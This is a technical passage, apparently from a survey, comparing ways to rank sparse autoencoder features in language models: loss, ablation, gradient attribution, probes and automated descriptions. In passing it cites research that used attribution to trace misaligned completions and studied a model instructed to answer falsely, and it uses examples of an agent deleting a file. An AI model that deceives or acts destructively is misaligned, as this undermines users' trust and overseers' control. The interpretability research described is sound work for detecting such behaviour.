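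Chanin later showed that some of these practical scores are unreliable, including spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. When these tests removed 500 features at a time, scores fell as SAEs trained. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Noisy scores correlate weakly with any other measure, so part of the disagreement in SAEBench probably comes from bad tests rather than a fault in patched-in loss.

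But the case against relying on reconstruction or loss alone doesn't depend on those two tests. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on sparse probing, which tracked true quality reasonably well on Chanin's artificial data, and they recovered the most accurate features in SynthSAEBench. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly than any practical metric in Chanin's tests, so it is precise, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In an easy artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, where all 3,200 true features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features.

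### Rare actions and chosen prompts

Averaging the loss over ordinary text hides rare effects, but well-chosen prompts can reveal them. Suppose an AI agent is about to choose between deleting a file and keeping it, and removing one feature cuts the probability of the "delete" token from 0.9 to 0.1. If "delete" is the next token in the text, the loss there rises by 2.2. If such a choice comes up once in ten million tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00000022. A punctuation feature that fires on every tenth token and lowers the loss by 0.001 each time would score about 450 times higher.

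With the same model and dictionary, the order reverses if the evaluation uses 200 prompts that each end just before the choice and measures the loss only on the next token. The deletion feature then scores 2.2, and the punctuation feature scores at most 0.001.

The ranking also depends on which answer counts as correct. If the reference text keeps the file, removing the deletion feature lowers the loss, so ranking features by how much their removal raises the loss would put it at the bottom. Researchers can avoid this by using KL divergence or by measuring the difference between the logits for "delete" and "keep". With either change, the method becomes a test of causal influence on one behavior.

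*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a project report from AI Safety Camp, shows why individual prompts still need checking. It studied how Gemma-2 2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers kept about 1,000 features and error terms, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms remained. The formula they used is much like the one for loss recovered.

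The average score was 0.83, but prompts on which the full model had low confidence distorted it by making the denominator close to zero. Across only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with a confident correct answer, the average was 0.53. Few of these prompts scored near 0.53, because the selected components worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

Removing the error terms from the residual stream was also very damaging, much more so than removing those from the outputs of individual layer components. Some of the damage may have come from giving the later layers unfamiliar inputs, but the error terms also seem to have carried some information about the sentence. When the researchers replaced them with error terms from a prompt that needed the other verb form, the model's answer shifted toward that form. No ranking of the dictionary's features would include this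 information.

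## Ranking features by their causal influence on outputs

Of the four measures, causal influence is closest to what people usually mean when they ask what a feature does. Its measured value depends on the output, the prompts, the token positions, the kind of ablation and how the error term is treated, and changing any of these can reorder the ranking.

### Five choices that affect the ranking

Suppose removing feature A lowers the logits of both "Rome" and "Milan" by 2, while removing feature B lowers only the "Rome" logit, by 1. A ranks higher by its effect on the "Rome" logit, but B ranks higher by its effect on the difference between the two logits, which removing A leaves unchanged. Ranking features by how often removing them changes the model's answer can give yet another order, because removing a feature may shift the logits a lot on prompts where the model is confident, yet never change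 the answer.

The choice of prompts matters because the effect of removing features can change sign from one prompt to another. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed the same ten features from Gemma-2-9B on several prompts. The probability of the right answer rose from 0.349 to 0.457 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak" but fell after "Italy's most widely spoken language is". Such changes can cancel out when averaged across prompts, as they can with patched-in loss.

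The choice of token positions to ablate matters because some features act only early in a prompt. Guo and colleagues estimated how removing single features affects the answers to various tasks. In 213 of the 548 cases with a non-negligible effect, the feature never fired on the last token of the prompt. An experiment that ablates features only on the last token would give all 213 a score of zero.

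*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different kinds of ablation on a common scale. It pairs each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false one. A dose of +1 leaves a component at its original value, 0 moves it halfway to its value on the partner, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose one neuron has the value 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, a second has 20 and 19, and both affect the answer equally per unit. Swapping changes them by 4 and 1, so the first neuron ranks higher. Setting them to zero changes them by 10 and 20, so the second ranks higher, but these are doses of −4 and −39, which put both neurons far outside the values they take on these prompts. For a sparse feature with strength 10 on one prompt and 0 on its partner, however, zero ablation and swapping are the same intervention.

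Mean ablation can activate a sparse feature on prompts where it was inactive when the mean comes from a narrow set of prompts. If a feature fires at strength 8 on one of four prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 2, so mean ablation reduces its activation by 6 on the first prompt and increases it by 2 on the other three.

Finally, the error term may carry some of the same information as a feature. If it also supports "Rome", removing the "Rome" feature may have little effect while the error term is present but a large effect once the error term is removed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats error terms as candidates alongside the features and estimates their effects too, which gives some idea of how much influence lies outside the dictionary.

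### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Researchers often estimate a feature's effect instead of running the ablation. Let F(x) be the chosen output as a function of the activation x on one token. Changing the strength of feature i from z_i to z_i′, while keeping the error term, moves the activation by (z_i′ − z_i)d_i. For a small change,

$$F\big(x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i\big) - F(x) \approx (z_i' - z_i)\,(\nabla F \cdot d_i)$$

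The right-hand side is the feature's attribution, which is the change in its strength times the gradient along its decoder direction. If that gradient is 0.5 and the feature has strength 4, removing the feature should lower the output by about 2. For an ablation on several tokens, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates for each token. The gradient formula for patched-in loss is the special case where F is the loss and the new strength is zero.

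In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a variant at OpenAI to look for the causes of misaligned answers, typically with an SAE of two million features. They skip the encoder, project the activation onto the feature's decoder direction, and measure the change as the difference between this projection and its average over many prompts. The projection can also pick up other features whose directions overlap with this one. With the earlier toy directions, an activation made only of east at strength 5 has a projection of 3 onto northeast, even if northeast is inactive.

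### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant during the edit, which is false when the output has saturated. Suppose an output depends on one feature's strength z through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and z is 8. The output is 0.9997 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0003. Attribution therefore predicts that removing the feature will lower the output by 0.003, but setting z to 0 actually lowers it by 0.5.

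Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from the old strength to the new one:

$$F\big(x + \Delta z\,d_i\big) - F(x) = \Delta z \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x + t\,\Delta z\,d_i\big)\cdot d_i \; dt$$

where Δz is the change in strength. This equation is exact for a smooth function, and in practice a sum over a few points approximates the integral. In the example, the slopes at strengths 7, 5, 3 and 1 are 0.0009, 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Each covers a stretch of length 2, so the estimated drop is 0.499.

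Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the error for attention heads and neurons. For a single feature, their formula becomes

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta z)^2\, d_i^{\top} H d_i + \text{smaller terms}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The attribution itself grows in proportion to Δz, but this error grows with its square. Doubling the edit therefore roughly doubles the error relative to the estimate, until the edit is so large that the "smaller terms" dominate.

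The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. The curvature term can be computed with one extra backward pass and used to correct the estimate, or to flag it as unreliable when the term is large relative to the estimate. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The check flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

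Even integrated gradients can leave large errors if it uses too few steps. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most influential heads, as a share of the range of true effects. Ten steps reduced the error from 18% to 3% on a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives an object, but only from 52% to 41% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. The method also takes a lot of compute because each head needs its own path. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more, and a dictionary has far more features than a model has heads. A sensible compromise is to screen all the features with attribution and then ablate the most promising ones.

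### Could cause and did cause

Some researchers rank features by the gradient alone, without multiplying by the change in strength. Suppose for some answer, feature A has a gradient of 3 and strength 0, while feature B has a gradient of 0.5 and strength 8. A ranks first by gradient because turning it up would raise the answer's logit faster, but B ranks first by attribution because removing it would lower the logit by about 4, while removing A would have no effect since it is already off.

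According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient finds features that could cause a completion, while attribution finds features that did cause it. The gradient is therefore suited to finding features to steer with, and attribution to explaining something the model has already done. For the same reason, they recommend computing attribution on text the model itself produced. With text from another source, attribution identifies the features that made that text more likely, but these may be unrelated to what the model would have written.

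### Why correlations do not determine an intervention's effect

People often use correlation to choose which features to steer or ablate. They rank features by how closely each one's strength follows a behavior across prompts, or they fit a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the output from the activation. Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, correlational evidence cannot determine what the intervention will do.

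If two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3, the model's output could be the first coordinate, or the first coordinate plus 100 times the second. Every correlation and probe fitted to these prompts is identical for the two models, but raising the second coordinate by 1 leaves the output unchanged in the first model and raises it by 100 in the second. Observed data also can't determine the effect of edits whenever the average edit includes a direction along which the observed activations never vary.

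In the experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This figure is high partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, and eleven points can vary in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. A larger sample would cover more directions. The proof also applies only to what someone can learn from activations and outputs, and anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly.

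Guo and colleagues then explain why a probe's prediction differs from the attribution. They prove that the gap has exactly three parts:

$$\text{probe's prediction} - \text{attribution} = s + c - e$$

- The Stein residual, s, arises because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the model's average slope at each prompt.
- The omitted-variable term, c, arises because the probe credits a feature with the effects of other things that vary along with it.
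- The edit–gradient covariance, e, arises because an ablation makes larger edits on some prompts than on others, and the model may be more or less sensitive on those prompts. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

They give a small example of each, in which the two possible activations in the first and last rows are equally likely:

| Activation x | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average change |
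|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two coordinates that are always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, a straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the second row, the probe uses the first coordinate, which predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. In the last row, the probe is right, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because the edit is big and the function curves. A gap between the probe and the attribution therefore doesn't always mean that the probe is wrong.

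### Tests on four models

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms and arithmetic, and the measured output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers compared only prompts with the same answer and length, because a probe fitted to all the prompts of a task would mostly reflect differences between answers. Many candidate features came from FDFI, which scores importance from activations and outputs without intervening. For these features, the attribution was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient.

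Guo and colleagues first steered with 380 feature-task pairs, chosen for their large probe coefficients. The attribution matched the effect of steering almost perfectly, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This is a weak test of attribution, because the steps changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient should be accurate at that scale. Larger steps on the FDFI features are more informative. When the step equaled the feature's highest observed strength, the attribution still had the right sign in 95–98% of cases but was off by more than half in 4–24%. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half in 65–74%.

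When single features were actually ablated, gradients predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature inactive there, which counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their signs still disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

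A ranking also needs the right sizes, and here the results were more mixed. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. Guo and colleagues also checked how often each score put the feature with the largest steering response first, in 28 combinations of model and task:

| Ranked by | Small push (one standard deviation) | Push equal to highest observed strength | Five times that push |
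|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FDFI score | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Random choice would succeed about three times, so the advantage of attribution had almost disappeared at the largest push.

They also ablated sets of up to ten features on prompts that had not been used to choose features by attribution. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23, but the average difference was too uncertain to show that either method was better. Part of the advantage may come from choosing the attribution sets to have the largest combined effect, so that their features mostly changed the output in the same direction. The other methods chose features one by one, so their effects could cancel.

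A smaller edit can change the output more than a larger one. On the prompt about Turkey, ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as long. The first feature was therefore 16 times larger on this prompt by squared length, the main component of reconstruction contribution.

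Delisle and Tan saw something similar for the massive activations that dominate reconstruction scores. They took the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most and, for each one, removed only the part of its contribution outside the dominant direction. Across nine models, this preserved between 71% and 107% of the summed effect. (It can exceed 100% because the effects of the two parts don't simply add up.)

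### Necessary and sufficient features

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two features is enough to make a model answer "Rome", removing one changes nothing, but turning up either produces the answer. If an "Italy" feature and a "capital city" feature are both required, removing either prevents the answer, but turning up only one doesn't produce it. Ablation would therefore rank the "Italy" and "capital city" features above the first two, and steering would rank them below.

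Features can also be necessary to different degrees. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to a single word and its variants. Removing these features lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven pairings of model and dictionary, which they take as evidence of necessity. But the average drop was only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, compared with 0.52 for numbers, and an effect can be statistically reliable yet too small to change what the model writes.

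Whether a feature is sufficient to change the output depends on the steering strength. In the steering experiments by Guo and colleagues, pushing an FDFI feature by its highest observed strength changed the first token of the answer in 5–22% of cases, depending on the model. Pushing it by five times that strength changed the token in 30–68% of cases. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so a steering result means little unless it is compared with equally strong pushes along other features.

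### When later layers compensate

Ablation can understate a feature's role if later parts of the model compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, although the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between heads.

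When one feature has another as a backup, ablation can understate its importance and attribution can overstate it. Suppose an answer's logit equals the larger of two features' strengths, which are 5 and 4. Removing the stronger feature lowers the logit by only 1 because the other takes over. Its attribution is −5 because the gradient is computed before the other feature takes over. The weaker feature scores zero by both methods. Their combined contribution of 5 shows up only when both are removed.

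Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation comes from later components that always oppose an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. They call these components counterweights. Suppose a component adds 10 to the logit difference between "True" and "False", and a counterweight responds by subtracting 3. Removing the component also removes the opposition, so the difference falls by 7. That is 3 less than the component contributed, which looks like compensation even though no new mechanism became active. The right score is 7 for the effect of removing the component from the whole model, and 10 for the component's own contribution.

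To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by different amounts. A backup would respond only once the signal fell below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. In four models judging true and false statements, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to changes in these neurons, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change explained 65–91% of the variation in responses at sizes in between. These components were neurons and similar directions in the model's weights. SAE features may behave differently, but the test would work for them too.

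Redundancy may also depend on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues tested single-word features in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models. After they removed one of these features, its word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Features from two other families of SAEs were harder to replace. The same kind of feature could therefore rank high in one dictionary and low in another.

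### Joint ablation and matched controls

Joint ablation can expose such redundancy. In the models where two neurons carried the true-or-false signal, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both affected later components more than weakening either one. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. But testing every combination is impractical, since 300 active features already form 44,850 pairs. Researchers therefore need another way to choose which features to ablate together, such as high attribution or similar decoder directions.

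A large joint effect also needs a control, because removing enough features of any kind may damage the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked SAE features by how well their decoder directions aligned with a truth probe, and separately by the gradient of the "True" minus "False" logit difference. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it on 1%.

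The figure rose to 27% with 54 shared features, but fell with more than about 96 because lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The advantage over probe-only features was smaller on statements left out of the ranking, where shared features reached 12% and probe-only features 8.5%.

The random sets were a weak control. Removing them barely changed the model's output distribution, probably because most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given token. Liu and Deng used a better control. They selected features whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent group of tokens, and paired each one with a feature that lacked this property but fired on the same token and had a matching norm. Removing the selected feature had a larger effect on the logit of its associated token in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared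 with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Since the size and place of the edit were the same, the difference must come from the feature's direction. But Liu and Deng measured only one token's logit, so the controls may still have strongly influenced other outputs.

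## Ranking features by how clear they are to people

To rank features by clarity, researchers test how well a short description predicts when a feature fires or how it changes the model's text. They can measure a feature's effect on an output without knowing what the feature represents. They judge separately how noteworthy a feature seems, because a label such as "deception" attracts attention whether or not it is accurate.

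### Writing a description

In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 and score the descriptions, as OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on ten million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
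2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature fires, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to a judge, usually another language model, and test how well it can predict where the feature fires in other passages.

The passages chosen in the second step affect the description. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "Eiffel Tower" and weakly on other Paris landmarks. A description based only on the strongest passages would be too narrow ("the Eiffel Tower"), while one based on passages from the whole range might be too broad ("famous places"). Paulo and colleagues saw both kinds of error. If the test also uses only the strongest passages, the narrow description looks more accurate than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore also reports scores from randomly selected passages.

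Some features fire too rarely for this procedure. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired fewer than 200 times in the ten million tokens, and 15% never fired. This was partly because the contexts were short, since only 5% never fired when contexts were 1,024 tokens long instead of 256. The describing model was given even shorter passages of 32 tokens, so a feature that tracks something across a long conversation would probably get a poor description and rank low, however important it is.

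### Scoring a description

The common scores differ in what the judge has to predict:

- For detection, the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage.
- For fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature really fires on them.
- For simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.

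If the real strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, a simulation of 0, 0, 5 and 0 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A simulation of 0, 5, 5 and 0 scores 0.58. Simulating one token at a time costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is "the word 'bank'". The judge will find the right token in a river passage, which raises the fuzzing score. But it will wrongly expect the feature to fire in passages about money, which lowers the detection score. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

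High accuracy can also overstate how well a description identifies a feature, because these tests often use equal numbers of passages where the feature does and doesn't fire. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of each kind. If the feature fires in one passage in 10,000 in ordinary text, it will fire in only about one in 1,100 of the passages the judge picks out. Using random passages also makes the test easy. The description "France" would score well for a feature that fires only on French wine, since few random passages mention France.

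Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used a more demanding test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without an SAE. Their descriptions of the neurons let a judge distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also ablated neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions. In the range where the neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage repairable by this method. The second result is better evidence of understanding because it shows that the descriptions captured much of what the neurons contribute to the model.

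### Describing what a feature does

A description based on activating texts can miss a feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires on texts about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the activating texts and the effect suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

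They tested two ways to describe effects. One turns the feature up on random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. The other is much cheaper and needs no run of the model. It converts the decoder direction d_i straight into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalization step and W_U is the matrix that produces its logits. This method skips the layers between the feature and the final normalization, so it can miss effects that depend on them. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

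Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored all the descriptions with two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge read text written with the feature turned up, along with text for two other random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

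Input-based descriptions generally did better on the input test, and effect-based descriptions did better on the output test. For SAE features from Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based descriptions and 55–57% with effect-based ones, where guessing would give 33%. Combining the two kinds usually gave the best results on both tests.

Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions of features' effects by measuring how much more probability a language model assigns to a description when given steered text instead of ordinary text. Across features, these effect scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. A ranking based on activating texts would therefore put some features with clear effects near the bottom, which matters to anyone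 choosing features for steering.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons represented the concepts described.

### Do people and language models agree?

Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings for 81 features. People read a description next to a passage and rated the match on a four-point scale, from unrelated to a correct description of the active tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.34 for a score based on text probabilities and 0.32 for one based on embeddings. With so few features, chance could explain the differences among the top three.

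Language models can therefore reasonably replace people in checking whether a description fits a text. But the experiment doesn't show that they agree with people about which features matter. The people and the models also worked from the same kind of evidence, so both could approve a description that omits the feature's effect.

### Clarity and noteworthiness

Automated scores measure how clear a feature is, not how noteworthy. Few people would care about a feature for closing brackets, even if it is perfectly clear. A safety researcher will notice a feature labeled "deception" even if the label is bad at predicting when the feature fires. Noteworthiness depends on what the reader is worried about, so a fraud investigator and a chemist could rank the same features very differently.

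Searching for alarming labels also tends to turn up mistakes. Suppose one feature in 10,000 concerns deception, but one description in 1,000 mentions deception by mistake. About ten of every eleven features with that label would then be mislabeled.

Even an accurate label can mislead. A "deception" feature might fire on crime novels, news about fraud and accusations of lying, none of which involve the model deceiving anyone. Someone who sees the feature active in a conversation may conclude that the model is lying, even though the activation is only evidence that the text is about deception.

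Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, offer an explanation for this mistake. A network's activity has too many dimensions to picture, so people prefer to think about one unit with a clear meaning. They then tend to assume that the examples represent everything the unit does and that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behavior, though examples alone don't support either assumption.

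Leavitt and Morcos also warn that a vivid picture, accurate or not, can make people feel that they understand. They point to heat maps meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. Some methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps still looked convincing because they highlighted edges, which people also notice.

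### The dispute over selective units in vision models

Vision researchers tested the link between clarity and importance years before SAEs became common. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in an image classifier responds to one class over the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

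Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on airplanes and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then ablated each unit and measured the effect on the loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

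Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance hides effects on single classes. In a network that recognizes 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. More selective units caused larger drops in the class they affected most. (Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit does exaggerate the size of these effects.)

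In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues avoided that problem by ranking units on one set of images and measuring the effect of removing them on another. In a similar network, the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these were removed, accuracy at deciding whether an image showed a ski resort fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all 365 classes barely changed.

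Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched human concepts best, so class selectivity is an imperfect measure of clarity. For example, a snow detector is easy to understand, but its selectivity for any one class may be low because it could help recognize both ski resorts and glaciers.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, raised a different objection, that selectivity is not comparable across layers. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6 when removed, while two in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, selectivity and damage are negatively correlated. When Amjad and colleagues removed progressively larger groups of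 units from one layer at a time, the more selective units generally mattered more.

This can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, a method that rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results for networks that used it.

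Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized average selectivity. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. The penalty also reduced the highest selectivity they could recover from any combination of units, so it hadn't simply moved the selectivity into such combinations.

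These experiments show that image classifiers can work well without much class selectivity, but networks that have selective units may still depend on them. The original finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's average importance across a whole network still holds. Selective units are worth studying, though, because some have large effects on particular classes. The dispute concerned class selectivity in image models, so it is only indirect evidence about SAE features in language models.

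### Tests with random baselines

A more direct test of clarity scores for SAEs is to check whether they fall when the model has learned little or nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. They described and scored 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored relatively low in small models.

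A control suggests why random models can score so well. When each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random model, "Paris" has the same input vector each time, and the random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to learn a "Paris" feature. This feature is easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing about Paris.

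Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. But spread alone doesn't show abstraction, since it was also high in the control, where the features meant nothing.

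Other tests did distinguish trained models from random ones. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* found a clear difference for one-layer models, which is consistent with the larger gap in small Pythia models. An experiment on chess games also found much more meaningful structure in trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its rare words already correspond to concepts. The effect-based score used by Paulo and colleagues distinguished a trained SAE from a randomly initialized one.

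Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only while their cosine similarity to the random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. They reported these scores for their baselines and for ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Baseline | Ordinary SAE |
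|---|---|---|
| Predicting firing from a description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the best-scoring baseline could still learn a lot. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a useful direction orthogonal to that start. The baseline's encoder could also learn when each feature should fire, which is what the descriptions have to predict.

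The stricter baselines mostly did worse. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions, where guessing gives 0.5. With a fixed random decoder, the score for changing facts was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. But in one comparison, the fixed decoder matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts from a single feature, scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

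They call their results a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". For ranking features, a clarity score of 0.87 means little until someone has run the same test on a random baseline. These experiments compared average scores for whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the model is more likely to use the clearest features within a trained dictionary than the others.

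### The case for the measure

The best argument for clarity is that people need to understand a finding before they act on it. Suppose attribution identifies one feature as the reason an AI agent deleted a file. Without a description of the feature, an engineer could switch it off but would not know which legitimate actions also depend on it or where else it might cause trouble. If the description is "requests that sound urgent", the engineer can reword the request to sound less urgent and check whether the agent still deletes the file.

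Leavitt and Morcos accept this use of clarity despite their criticism. They consider intuition essential for building understanding, as long as researchers turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. Describing every feature in a dictionary is also affordable. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features, plus about $6,800 to score all the descriptions by fuzzing.

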